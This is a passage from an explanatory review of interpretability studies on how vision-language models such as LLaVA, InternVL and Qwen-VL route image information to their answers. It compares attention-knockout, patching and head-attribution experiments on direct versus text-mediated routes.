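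In the most useful control, Zhang and colleagues gave detailed written captions instead of images to Vicuna-13B, the language model from which LLaVA-1.5-13B was built. On the two question types they tried, blocking the last position from reading the captions lowered the answer's probability in the lower layers, while blocking it from reading the image in LLaVA had almost no effect. The method can therefore detect a direct read from the material before the question, which makes the missing effect in LLaVA more credible. The comparison isn't perfect, because LLaVA's training changed the language model as well as its input.

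### Describing an image from the instruction alone

When attention is blocked only within a sliding window of layers, information can still pass through the other layers. Kaduri and colleagues ruled this out by blocking every layer at once. They used InternVL2-76B, which combines a 6-billion-parameter image encoder with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and asked it to "describe the image" for about 80 everyday photographs from the COCO collection.

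When a model writes a long description, the last position changes with each word, because each new word joins the sequence and the model predicts the next one from its position. The direct route in this setting therefore consists of the edges from the image to all the generated tokens. The text-mediated route runs through the text of the prompt, which Kaduri and colleagues call the query.

| Block, in every layer | What can still read the image | F1 score |
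|---|---|---|
| No effective damage | Query and generated tokens | About 0.8 |
| image→generated | Query tokens only | 0.4 |
| image→query | Generated tokens only | 0 |

When the direct route from the image to the generated words was closed in every layer, the descriptions kept about half of their attainable score, so any information they contained about the picture must have come through the query. This is stronger evidence than finding no effect when the route is closed in a window of nine layers. When only the direct route was open, the score was zero.

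GPT-4 assigned these scores, and Kaduri and colleagues checked its judgments against those of human raters. The raters saw a description and the name of an object and said whether the object appeared in the text. The test covered 316 objects from 20 images. After the researchers removed over 100 responses that went against the majority, GPT-4 agreed with the raters 95.7% of the time. The raters agreed with each other on 92.2% of responses. GPT-4 is thus reliable enough to distinguish scores as far apart as 0.8, 0.4 and 0, though the scores cover only objects, not their colours or positions.

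LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model about a tenth of the size, gave similar overall results. Its descriptions of three photographs show what a middling score means in practice:

| Photograph | What remained with image→generated blocked | What went wrong | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeons around a piece of bread | A group of pigeons | The bread disappeared | 0.67 |
| A soldier with a phone | A man in military uniform, other people | The phone and a bottle disappeared, and a backpack appeared | 0.60 |
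| A cat in a bathroom sink | A cat | The sink and bottles disappeared, and a chair took their place | 0.33 |

The model still identified the subject of each picture but filled in the surroundings with plausible guesses. Kaduri and colleagues conclude that the query tokens store global information about the image.

They also varied the layer at which each block began. Descriptions improved as the block started later, mostly as the starting point moved through the middle of the network. In InternVL2, letting the generated tokens attend to the image only in layers 20 to 40 of 80 was enough to produce descriptions close to the originals. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the important layers made up a larger share of the network, from about layer 4 to layer 20 of 32.

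The test with layers 20 to 40 also serves as a control. It blocked the generated tokens from attending to the image in the other three quarters of the layers and did little damage, so removing many edges doesn't by itself explain the fall to 0.4 under a complete block. The generated tokens get something from the image in layers 20 to 40 that the query doesn't supply.

### What a score of zero can show

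The complete failure under the image→query block is the study's most striking result and the one that needs the most caution. InternVL2 often responded to the block by repeating "I'm sorry" in a loop. Such output isn't an attempt at a description, so it reveals little about where a description would get its content. The block stops the query tokens from attending to some 1,600 image tokens. As a result, the query tokens have vectors unlike those the model had in training, and the generated tokens attend to these vectors in every layer. The model may also be responding as if the user had sent no picture.

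LLaVA-1.5-7B is a better test because it kept writing fluent English, although its descriptions were mostly wrong. For two of the three photographs above, it described a person in a tie, once outside a shop and once in front of a computer, and both descriptions scored zero. The generated tokens had access to every image patch in every layer, yet the descriptions contained hardly any information from the image. This supports the text-mediated view more strongly than repeated apologies do.

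The third photograph is an exception. With the query cut off from the image, LLaVA still described a black and white cat, although it put the cat on a table instead of in the sink. This description scored 0.28, only slightly below the 0.33 for the one written with the generated tokens cut off instead. The cat could be a lucky guess, since cats are common in photographs, or some information about the subject could have reached the description directly.

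The template tokens create a separate problem. Kaduri and colleagues never say which group these tokens belong to, but they divide the whole sequence into image, query and generated tokens, so the template tokens can only belong to the query. Their count of 60 query tokens supports this, because "describe the image" takes only a handful and the rest most likely come from the chat format.

If the query does include the template, it also includes the last position of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first word of its description. The image→query block would then stop that position, the instruction and every other template token after the image from reading the image, while the image→generated block would let all of them read it. A score of zero would show that some text between the image and the description has to read the image, but not that the words of the instruction have to,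 because the block would also close the path image→template→last. The 0.4 is ambiguous in the same way, since part of the information behind it may have passed through template tokens.

Taken together, the two studies' results point in the same direction, but they don't test quite the same path. Zhang and colleagues separate the question from the last position, but they block attention only within a window of layers, so information can still pass at other layers. Kaduri and colleagues block every layer, but their token group probably mixes the instruction, the template and the last position.

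### The details that the query leaves out

The score of 0.4 also means that about half of the attainable score depends on reading the image directly. Kaduri and colleagues examined the objects that disappeared when the generated tokens lost access to the image, such as the soldier's phone. They outlined these objects with an automatic segmentation tool and discarded poor outlines by hand. This left 231 objects in 68 images for InternVL2 and 115 objects in 57 images for LLaVA-1.5.

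They then let the models generate text normally and checked which image tokens the word for each object attended to. They counted a hit when the image token with the most attention lay on the object or within one token of it. In InternVL2, the hit rate was 9.7% in the first ten layers, rose to 72.8% in layers 30 to 40, and fell to 26.3% in the next ten. In LLaVA-1.5, it peaked at just under 60%, between layers 16 and 24.

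Attention weight alone would not prove that the model used those patches. The knockout adds the missing evidence, because the same objects disappeared from the descriptions when the generated tokens could not attend to the image. The sample contains only objects that the query had failed to preserve, so the hit rates describe how the model finds such details, not objects in general.

Kaduri and colleagues found that LLaVA could reach an F1 score above 0.8 when its generated tokens had direct access to only a small percentage of the image tokens, those with the highest attention weights. This suggested a way to save computation. After describing an image once, the model can keep the query tokens, which already hold information from the image, and the 5% of image tokens that received the most attention. It then answers further questions from this compressed context.

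They tested the idea on the perception tasks of MME, a benchmark that asks two yes-or-no questions about each picture. Random guessing would get half the questions right, and would get both questions right for a quarter of the pictures.

| What InternVL2 could use | Tokens | Questions right | Both questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full image | 1,695 | 84.8% | 70.6% |
| Query tokens and 5% of image tokens | 201 | 81.5% | 64.5% |
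| Query tokens and 2% of image tokens | 151 | 77.2% | 55.9% |
| Query tokens alone | 60 | 61.0% | 28.5% |
| 2% of image tokens alone | 91 | 62.4% | 31.8% |
| A written description of the image | 172 | 73.2% | 56.1% |

Kaduri and colleagues describe the compressed context as 20 times smaller than the original, with 96% of its question-answering performance. The 20-fold reduction applies only to the image tokens. By the study's own counts, the whole context shrinks from 1,695 tokens to 201, or about 8 times. The 96% figure is correct for single questions (81.5 against 84.8), but the share falls to 91% when the model has to get both questions about a picture right.

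The row for the query tokens alone is the most informative about the route from image to text. Without any image tokens, the model did only a little better than guessing overall. It correctly answered 73.5% of the questions about the type of scene and 72.5% of those about artworks, but only 46.7% of those about colour and the same share of those about counting. The query tokens held the gist of the picture but very little that would help answer a specific question. Adding 2% of the image tokens raised the overall score by 16 points, although the model did hardly better with those image tokens alone than with the query tokens alone.

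This seriously limits the claim that the prompt stores the image, but it has less bearing on short answers like those in GQA. In the MME test, the query tokens attended to the image under the instruction "describe the image", before any question about colour or number appeared, and the causal mask prevented them from changing afterwards. When a user asks whether a door is wood or metal, the question tokens already include the word "door" when they attend to the image, so they can extract details that a general instruction would miss.

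## The view that the answer position reads the image directly

The rival view is that the question determines what information the model needs, and the last position then gets the answer directly from the image tokens. Blocking image→last should therefore substantially impair the model's answers, especially when the blocked tokens show the object the user is asking about. Kaduri and colleagues found this dependence for small details in long descriptions. The main evidence comes from tasks that require the model to name an object the prompt doesn't mention. The GQA questions chosen by Zhang and colleagues never required this.

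### Finding the object among the image tokens

The last position can read "dog" from the dog's patches only if those patches contain that information. Neo and colleagues considered whether the tokens at the dog's location describe the dog, or whether the encoder gathers the important facts about the picture into register tokens, a few background tokens with unusually long vectors.

To find out, they collected 4,318 simple photographs from COCO, each with a small object that was the only one of its kind. They kept a photograph only if the model identified the object correctly and then failed when noise covered it, which removed cases where the model could infer the object from its surroundings. They then replaced chosen image tokens with an average image vector before the first layer and counted how many correct identifications became wrong.

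They checked this in three ways. The model described the picture, answered a yes-or-no question about the object, or answered an open question such as "What is on the bed?" For the open questions they picked 100 images by hand. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5:

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Lost from description | Yes-or-no answers lost | Open answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
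| Object and a one-token border | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Register tokens | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |
| Highest-scoring by a gradient method | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The token counts come from the first two tests. Replacing the object and its border did far more damage than replacing a slightly larger number of random tokens, so the information is mostly local. It spreads a little beyond the object's outline, since adding the border more than doubled the losses. Replacing the register tokens hardly affected naming.

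Neo and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the image tokens. In 170 photographs with larger objects, they looked for the layer where the most object tokens translated into the object's name. This tended to be around layer 26, and on average 23.7% of the object tokens translated into the name there. Some tokens were more specific than the name, such as those on a patterned sweater that translated into pieces of words like "diamond". The image tokens therefore come to hold something close to the word the model needs, although this alone doesn't show that the last position reads it from them.

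### Hiding the object from the last position

Neo and colleagues tested this view with attention knockout on the 100 open questions. They blocked attention in five overlapping groups of layers, one group at a time, and then in all layers. A score of 1.00 means that the model lost no correct answers.

| Edges blocked | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
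| object→last | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| object and border→last | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| other image tokens→last | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

The middle row is the main evidence for the direct route. Hiding the object and its border from a single position in layers 15 to 24 eliminated 18% of the model's correct answers, and hiding them in every layer eliminated 33%. A two-token border gave almost the same results. In a second model, LLaVA-Phi-3, attention knockout over a sliding window of ten layers also did the most damage in the middle to late layers.

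The number of blocked edges can't explain this damage. In layers 15 to 24, hiding all the other image tokens caused a drop of only 4%, although they usually far outnumber the object tokens. The last position evidently depends on specific information from the object's part of the picture.

The 0.88 for the other image tokens in the first ten layers is harder to interpret. Neo and colleagues suggest that the model takes in the context of the scene in those layers. But blocking layers 5 to 14 caused no loss, so the damage depends on layers 1 to 4. Because this block removes most of the image, some of the 12% loss may only reflect disturbed attention weights, as in Fan and colleagues' control experiment.

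The experiment is also small. The percentages for the open questions are all multiples of one ninetieth, which implies that the model had answered 90 of the 100 correctly. If so, it lost 16 correct answers with the block in layers 15 to 24 and 30 with the block in all layers. Differences of one or two hundredths in the table amount to one or two questions.

### Does the last row hold a summary?

The model might instead first collect a summary of the picture in a few image tokens and pass that on, so that the image could reach the answer without the last position reading the object's patches. Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, had proposed this for factual questions such as "Name a movie directed by this director", asked about a photograph of Christopher Nolan.

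Basu and colleagues measured how much each image token contributed to the final word of the phrase that refers to the picture, here "director". The measure combines the attention weight with the vector the heads extract. In LLaVA, the largest contributions came in the first attention layer, from roughly the last 36 of the 576 image tokens. The pattern held across three sets of questions. They suggested that these tokens might summarise the image information relevant to the question, and left the idea for later research.

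To test whether the model summarizes the image in the last row of image tokens, Neo and colleagues blocked that row from attending to the other image tokens. If the model relied on such a summary, it should have lost the ability to answer, but its score stayed at 1.00 for every group of layers and for all layers together. LLaVA-Phi-3 also showed minimal effects.

This is good evidence that the language model doesn't need to build a summary in the last row when it names objects. It doesn't quite settle the original hypothesis, partly because a row contains only 24 tokens. About a third of the tokens that Basu and colleagues singled out therefore lie in the row above, where the block left attention intact.

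The more serious problem is timing. In the first attention layer, the word "director" attends to the image tokens as they come from the adapter, before they have exchanged any information inside the language model. Any summary available at that point must come from the image encoder, so blocking attention in the language model can't remove it. The summary also can't be specific to the question, because the encoder never receives the question.

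The token replacement experiment is better evidence against this version. In a typical picture, replacing the object's tokens left most of the last row intact, including anything the encoder had stored there, yet the model lost 87% of its open answers. A summary made by the encoder in the last row is therefore not enough to name a small object. It could still matter for recognising a film director, which Neo and colleagues didn't test.

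### Why most answers survive the block

Two thirds of the answers stayed correct when the object was hidden from the last position in all layers. If that position read the object directly, one might expect nearly every answer to be wrong.

Guessing explains only a small part of this. When Neo and colleagues replaced the object and its border with average vectors, 13% of the open answers survived, and those must have come from the surroundings, from traces of the object elsewhere in the image, or from luck. So 87% of the answers depended on the object's tokens, but only 33% depended on the last position reading them directly, which is about 38% of the answers that needed the object. For the rest, some other position could read the object and pass the information on.

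Many other positions could have passed information about the dog to the last position. Neo and colleagues had started the reply with "It is a", so the last position was the word "a". The words "It" and "is" could still read the dog's image tokens, as could the colon, the pieces of "ASSISTANT", the question tokens and the image tokens that come after the dog. The researchers didn't block these paths one by one, so their experiment doesn't show how much information went through the question. They also never hid the whole image from the last position at once.

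Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, measured how much these other readers matter. They gave models a photograph of a fruit and an unrelated maths puzzle, and asked for a reply that begins "The fruit in the image is". When the model was about to write the fruit's name, they hid the whole image in all layers, either from the current position alone or from every position after the image. The table shows the percentage of fruits named correctly:

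| Model | No block | Hidden from current position | Hidden from all later positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 65.1 | 6.4 | 31.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 64.9 | 33.4 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.8 | 36.1 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.3 | 46.7 | 28.5 |

In the two larger models, the position that produces the name reads the image directly, and the positions before it hold part of the same information. LLaVA-OneVision-7B lost 31.5 points when the image was hidden only from the name-producing position, and a further 18.4 points when it was hidden from the others as well. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the two losses were almost equal.

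Even with the image completely hidden, the scores stay well above zero. Gupta and colleagues found that LLaVA-OneVision-7B often guessed common fruits such as apples and bananas, which are sometimes right. The Qwen models could recover afterwards, because the block applied only while they wrote the name. In one reply, a model first denied that the picture showed oranges and then called it a close-up of oranges, which counted as correct.

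The smallest model did much worse when only one position was blocked from attending to the image than when all positions were, even though blocking all of them removes more information. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to replies that denied there was a fruit or used a noun from the maths puzzle, such as "money". Reading such numbers too literally can therefore mislead, because some of the damage from blocking one position can come from confusion rather than a missing fact.

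### Which attention heads carry the image

Kim and colleagues searched within layers for the individual heads that carry image information to the text. They studied ten models from four families and asked each one, "What is the main object in the image? Please answer with a single word." The prompt contains no hint about the object, so the answer has to come from the picture.

Kim and colleagues first cut off one attention head at a time from the image. In 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the correct answer's score. They suspected that when one head is cut off, others compensate, an effect known as self-repair.

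Suppose two heads can each deliver "dog" to the text. Cutting either one changes nothing, because the other still works, and a test of single heads would dismiss both. The solution is to cut many heads at once, so that a head's usual substitutes are often missing too. Kim and colleagues call their version of this head attribution. For each photograph, it works as follows:

1. Choose 75% of the model's heads at random and cut them off from the image. The keys and values that these heads would compute from the image give way to averages from 100 other photographs, and the heads go on reading text as usual.
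2. Run the model and record the logit of the correct answer, which is its raw score before the softmax. Rescale it so that 0 is the score with all heads cut off and 1 is the score with none cut off.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times with a new random choice of heads.
4. Use 80% of the runs to fit a linear model that predicts the score from the list of intact heads:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) = b + \sum_n \theta_n x_n$$

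5. Check the predictions on the other 20% of the runs.

Here $x_n$ is 1 if head $n$ is intact and 0 if it is cut off, $b$ is a constant, and $\theta_n$ is the estimated contribution of head $n$. In the example with two interchangeable heads, each head's partner is cut off in about three quarters of the runs, and the head's own effect shows in those runs.

The linear model assumes that contributions add up, which isn't true of interchangeable heads. It still predicted the scores well, explaining 82% of the variation in LLaVA-1.5-7B and between 77% and 92% across the ten models.

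Kim and colleagues then checked whether the heads with the largest contributions really matter, using two measures:

- **Faithfulness** is the score when only the selected heads can read the image. A perfect selection would reach 1.
- **Completeness** is the score when the selected heads are cut off and all the others can read the image. Despite the name, a perfect selection would reach 0, because no other head could then supply the answer.

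Choosing heads by head attribution took fewer heads to get faithfulness above 0.8 and completeness below 0.2 than choosing them at random, by the effect of cutting each one alone, or by the attention weight they place on the image. Attention weight is therefore a poor practical guide to which heads are important, and it also showed no significant correlation with their contributions.

Completeness required many more heads than faithfulness, and the gap grew with model size. A fairly small group of heads is enough to produce the answer, but a much larger group must be removed before the answer disappears. This redundancy makes it less surprising that so many answers survived when Neo and colleagues hid the object from one position.

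The important heads generally lie in the middle to later layers, which fits the drop that Neo and colleagues found in layers 15 to 24. Kim and colleagues list the five strongest heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B for each of three photographs, which show a dog, a boat and a doughnut. All of these heads are in layers 14 to 20, and one appears on all three lists. The logit lens translates the output of the strongest head for the dog into words including "dog", "fetch" and "water". It produces nothing recognisable for some of the other strong heads.

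The model also tends to use the same heads for similar objects. The heads' contributions hardly changed when Kim and colleagues reworded the prompt in nine ways, and the patterns were similar for sketches and clip art. So the choice of heads doesn't seem to depend on a particular phrasing or style of picture.

### Template tokens as readers

Head attribution identifies which heads read the image, but not at which text tokens they do so. Kim and colleagues therefore kept the smallest group of heads with a faithfulness above 0.8 and blocked one text token at a time from attending to the image. Blocking the last token, the colon, lowered the score most, and the tokens that make up "ASSISTANT" also mattered. No word of the question reached the threshold for importance, a 5% loss in the score.

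A test of single tokens could miss information that several question words share. Kim and colleagues dealt with this by doing the reverse. They let only the important tokens read the image and cut off everything else, including the whole question. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the important tokens were the colon and two of the four pieces of "ASSISTANT", and 97.7% of the score remained. The other models gave similar results:

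| Family | Score preserved, by model size |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7B: 98%; 13B: 92% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 7B: 95%; 13B: 89% |
| InternVL2.5 | 1B: 94%; 2B: 93%; 4B: 93%; 8B: 82% |
| Qwen2-VL | 2B: 99%; 7B: 82% |

This is the clearest evidence against the idea that image information always has to pass through the question. When the task is to name the main object, the model hardly needs the question tokens to read the image. The template tokens can also read the object and pass it on, which may explain why hiding the object from the last position alone isn't enough.

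The result supports the direct view but also modifies it, because part of the information travels along image→template→last, which isn't strictly a direct route. Kim and colleagues propose that the meaning of the question first moves forward to the template tokens and the last position, where certain attention heads use it to retrieve the relevant information from the image.

The percentages are shares of the score that the selected heads deliver, which is only a little over 80% of the normal score. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, that leaves about 78% of the normal score. The selection also leaves out many redundant heads, some of which might carry image information to the question tokens in an ordinary run, so the experiment shows only that the model can name the object without that path. In all four families, the largest model preserved the smallest share, so the question tokens may matter more as models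 grow.

Both this study and the one by Neo and colleagues test object naming, and both acknowledge that the results may not extend to other tasks. The question "What is the main object in the image?" especially favours the direct view. It mentions no object, such as a bed or a door, that the model would have to find in the image first, so the question tokens need little information from the image. "What is on the bed?" does mention one, but Neo and colleagues never blocked the question tokens from reading the image.

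### What the question passes on

More recent experiments have tested the proposed division of labour directly by changing what the heads read instead of only blocking them. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) showed Qwen3-VL-8B six-panel comic strips and asked about each panel in turn. They looked for heads whose attention from the last position moved to whichever panel the question was about. They called the top 100 of the model's 1,152 heads gaze heads. These gaze heads are concentrated in layers 20 to 28.

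They then asked a general question about the strip and forced the gaze heads' attention to the image onto one chosen panel. The answer described that panel in 83.1% of cases, against 16.7% expected by chance. Forcing other, randomly chosen heads had no such effect, and forcing all heads at once produced gibberish.

Another test makes it unlikely that the intervention worked partly through the question tokens, even though it was active while the model processed the prompt. Gandikota and Bau switched the target panel every 50 tokens while the model was writing, and the text moved to the new panel within a few tokens. The model had already processed the question by then, and later tokens can't change that processing, so the new content must have come from the image through the words the model was generating. Similar heads appeared in Qwen3-VL models from 2 to 32 billion parameters and in several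 other designs, but not in some model families that keep the image encoder frozen during training.

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) followed the path from the question to the image in the same 8-billion-parameter model. Each test picture was a row of four panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside it. The question was "What is the letter inside the star?", and the reply began with "Answer:", so the last position was again a colon.

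They ran the model on two different pictures and copied selected internal vectors from one run into the other. If the answer changed, the new letter revealed what the copied vectors had contained. The results point to three steps:

- In layers 15 to 21, a group of heads at the word "star" finds the panel with the star.
- Mostly in layers 19 to 23, other heads carry the location of that panel to the colon.
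- In layers 19 to 34, a set of 32 gaze heads at the colon uses the location to read the letter from the image.

To test what "star" contributes, Gandikota and colleagues had the first group of heads take information from the other picture, which had different letters, while keeping their attention weights from the original. The answer stayed the same in 95.4% of cases. When they did this to the gaze heads at the colon, the answer changed to the other picture's letter in 93.7% of cases. The question token therefore passes on the answer's location, and the last position reads the letter at that location.

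This supports the order of events that Kim and colleagues proposed, with one important difference. Here a question token has to read the image, because the model can't determine which panel to read until it has found the star. Blocking image→question should therefore ruin the answer even though the letter never needs to pass through the question. A large drop from that block is thus compatible with the last position reading the answer directly from the image.

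Gandikota and colleagues also hid the image from every text position except the word "star" and the colon, where only the 32 gaze heads could attend to it. The model still gave the right letter in 95.1% of cases, compared with 4.8% when random heads replaced the gaze heads. The mechanism is specialised, however. When the panels contained three-letter words and the question asked for the whole word, the model answered correctly in only 16.1% of cases under the same restriction. In most of the other cases, it gave just the first letter.

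The gaze heads were sufficient but not necessary. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked only these heads from attending to the image, 88.2% of the answers remained correct, because information about the letter had also reached the tokens between "star" and the colon. When they also blocked that path, 2.6% of the answers were correct. The seven tokens in between are the question mark, the word "Answer", and five tokens from the chat template.

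## The view that the route depends on the task and the prompt

Both views could be right about the questions their supporters tested. Salazar and colleagues argue that a model can use either route, and that the task, the kind of image and the form of the prompt determine which one supplies the answer. Their main evidence comes from causal patching, which leaves every attention edge in place and swaps internal vectors between two runs of the model.

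### Swapping vectors between two images

Suppose one picture shows a red circle and another shows a red star in the same place. The question for both is "What is the shape of the object in the image?" The experimenters run the model on the star and save its internal vectors. They then run it on the circle and, at a chosen layer, replace the vectors of one group of tokens with the saved ones. If the model now answers "star", it must have used information that those tokens held at that layer, since nothing else in the run came from the star picture.

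The question has to be identical in both runs so that the vectors at the question positions differ only in the information they received from the image. Swapping them then transfers only visual information.

The restoration score measures how far a patch moves the model towards the other picture's answer:

$$\text{restoration score} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{circle}}}{P_{\text{star}} - P_{\text{circle}}}$$

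The three terms are the probabilities of the word "star" in the patched run, in a normal run on the circle, and in a normal run on the star. If they are 0.65, 0.05 and 0.85, the score is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75, which means the patch has raised the probability three quarters of the way from its circle value to its star value. Salazar and colleagues limit the score to between 0 and 1 and use only pairs where the model answers correctly for both pictures.

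The image tokens, the question tokens and the last position were patched separately. On the direct route, patching the image tokens should have an effect until the answer has reached the last position, and patching the question tokens should never have one. On the text-mediated route, the effect should move from the image tokens to the question tokens and then to the last position.

Patching uses vectors saved from an ordinary run, so it avoids the rescaling of attention weights that complicates knockout. However, the patched run contains parts of two different images, which never happens in normal use.

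### Three tasks, two kinds of image

The experiments cover three tasks:

- **Recognition** asks what an object is.
- **Relations** asks "Where is the {A} in relation to the {B}?"
- **Localization** asks "Where is the {A} in the image?"

For each task, Salazar and colleagues drew 400 pictures of coloured shapes on a white background. Each picture has one shape at the top, bottom, left or right, and the relations pictures add a second shape in the centre. The researchers also used photographs. For recognition, these came with the questions Neo and colleagues had written, and the reply again began with "It is a". For the two spatial tasks, they made the second picture of each pair by flipping the photograph horizontally, which turns "left" into "right".

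The clearest test gives the two routes conflicting information. The researchers patched the question tokens in every layer so that they held information from one picture while the image tokens held information from the other. The table shows how often the answer followed the question tokens in three sizes of Qwen3-VL. In all other cases it followed the image tokens.

| Task | Images | Pairs (4B) | 4B | 8B | 32B |
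|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Shapes | 200 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recognition | Photographs | 61 | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Relations | Shapes | 200 | 98.0% | 79.5% | 100% |
| Relations | Photographs | 959 | 91.4% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| Localization | Shapes | 200 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Localization | Photographs | 1,770 | 89.9% | 85.1% | 94.1% |

The relations result is strong evidence for the text-mediated route. The last position could attend to the original picture in every layer, yet the 4-billion-parameter model nearly always gave the answer that matched the question tokens. For recognition, its answers mostly matched the original picture instead, although a separate test with noise images shows that the question tokens carry the object's identity.

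These percentages are shares of answers. When two sources conflict, the slightly stronger one can determine the answer every time, so 98% doesn't mean that 98% of the visual information passes through the question.

The recognition result also doesn't establish a strictly direct route. Salazar and colleagues never patched the template tokens, which still took in information from the original image. An answer that came by image→template→last would therefore count as following the image, and Kim and colleagues found that template tokens take in much of the image information when a model names the main object. The result does rule out the question tokens as the usual source.

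Localization is surprising because information takes different routes on different pictures even when the question is the same. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the model first has to find the right object among the distracting ones in a photograph, but doesn't need to search when the picture is a single shape on a white background. They didn't test this by adding distractors one at a time.

The result for localizing shapes is less secure than the 0% suggests. The model scored 100% when the scoring compared only "top", "bottom", "left" and "right", but Salazar and colleagues found that its unrestricted first choice was "center" for 184 of the 400 pictures and never "top" or "bottom". The model evidently had trouble telling which answers were expected. Still, the direct pattern remained when the prompt listed the four valid answers, so the scoring alone probably doesn't explain it.

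### Layer by layer, and in other models

Patching one layer at a time gives similar results for the 4-billion-parameter model. In recognition, the image tokens keep a high restoration score throughout the network, and patching the question tokens has no effect at any layer. In relations, the effect moves as expected from the image tokens to the question tokens in the intermediate layers, then to the last position. Localization follows the recognition pattern for shapes, but for photographs, patching the question tokens in the middle layers gives a restoration score of nearly 100%.

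Salazar and colleagues repeated the question-token test with windows of three layers to allow for information shared between neighbouring layers. The preferred routes didn't change.

InternVL3.5-4B, from a different family, shows the same patterns with somewhat lower scores for the question tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B differs only in that localization is text-mediated for shapes as well as photographs, so the kind of picture doesn't change the route in every model.

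LLaVA-1.5 matters most for the earlier dispute because both Neo and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used it. The model showed a direct pattern for recognition and a text-mediated one for relations, which makes it easier to believe both teams. However, it answered only 28.5% of the relations questions about shapes correctly, against 24.8% without the picture, so the few pairs that passed the accuracy filter must include many lucky guesses. The photographs are better evidence because the model scored between 73% and 100%, depending on the collection, on the left-or-right questions used for patching.

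### Listing the possible answers

The prompts in these tests ended with "Answer with a single word." Salazar and colleagues also tried a version that listed the candidates, such as "Answer only with circle, square, star, triangle." This change altered the route for recognition in Qwen3-VL-4B. Patching the question tokens never turned "circle" into "star" with the original prompt, but patching them in the middle layers often did when the prompt listed the candidates. Photographs showed the same shift.

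Difficulty can't explain the change, because the model recognised all the shapes correctly under both prompts. For relations and localization, the list made the effects somewhat stronger or weaker but did not change the main route.

Rewording the question had no such effect. The researchers tried three other wordings for each task with shapes, including "State the position of the {A} relative to the {B}." In the relations task, the share of answers that followed the question tokens stayed between 86.5% and 98% for shapes and between 87.1% and 93.7% for photographs. The share ranged from 83.7% to 93.5% for localization on photographs and stayed at 0% for recognition of shapes. Starting the model's reply with a phrase such as "The {A} is located at the" didn't change the routes either.

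One plausible reason for the list effect is that the word "star" in the prompt gives the model a place to record that the picture matches it. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in "wood or metal" questions, where much more information flowed from the image to the correct option than to the wrong one. But Salazar and colleagues patched all the question tokens together, so their experiment doesn't show whether the listed words are the ones that matter. The list also makes the prompt longer and changes its last words, and Salazar and colleagues report the comparison for only one model.

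### Location stored in the names of objects

Two other teams used patching to study spatial questions and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that favours the text-mediated route. It used questions of the form "Is the thermometer to the left or right of the desktop?" and pictures from COCO-spatial, a set of everyday photographs with labelled spatial relations.

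Kang and colleagues ran the model on each photograph and its mirror image, then swapped the vectors of chosen tokens between the two runs at one layer. They scored the result on a scale similar to the restoration score, with 0 for the original belief and 1 for the mirrored one. Swapping the image tokens had a strong effect in early layers that faded with depth, while the effect of swapping all the text grew. The growth in late layers is weak evidence about the route, because the text also includes the positions from which the model produces its answer. Swapping only the object names changed the answer within a narrow band of middle layers, which is stronger evidence.

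The team then tried to isolate what those names contain. They placed objects at each cell of a 4-by-4 grid and recorded the vector $\phi_o(i,j)$ at the name of object $o$ when it was in cell $(i,j)$. Subtracting the object's average over all cells removes what is specific to the object. Averaging the remainders over $N$ objects leaves a vector for the location, which Kang and colleagues call a spatial ID:

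$$\Delta(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\left[\phi_o(i,j) - \bar{\phi}_o\right]$$

If the model uses these vectors, adding the "far right" vector to the word "thermometer" and subtracting the "far left" vector should make the model more likely to answer "right". In 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters, this kind of steering reversed which of the two answers was more likely in a median of about 64% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length.

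The comparison shows that the direction of the vector matters, but it is less informative about how the model normally works, because the team scaled each steering vector to five times the length of the word's own vector. This scaling may be why even random vectors reversed so many answers. The mirror swap is better evidence of how the model normally works, since it inserts only vectors the model produced itself.

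The location isn't entirely confined to object names. In one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding the vectors to the object names reversed 72% of answers, and adding them to the words "left" and "right" reversed 48%. In LLaVA-13B, the figures were 48% and 15%.

Besides spatial questions, Kang and colleagues tested questions that contained colour words, using 100 pairs of pictures in which two objects stayed in place but exchanged colours. Swapping the vectors at the colour words changed the model's belief in the middle layers much more than swapping those at other words did. In the example they show, swapping the vector at the object's name had no effect. They infer that the vector at each colour word holds the location of that colour, and that the model matches this to the location held at the object's name. When a question lists colours, visual information can therefore affect the answer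 through the listed words.

### Colour read from the image

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) reached a different result in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*. Their simplest pictures show three coloured squares in a row or column. The model has to use a spatial relation to name a colour, completing a sentence such as "The color of the square to the left of the green square is".

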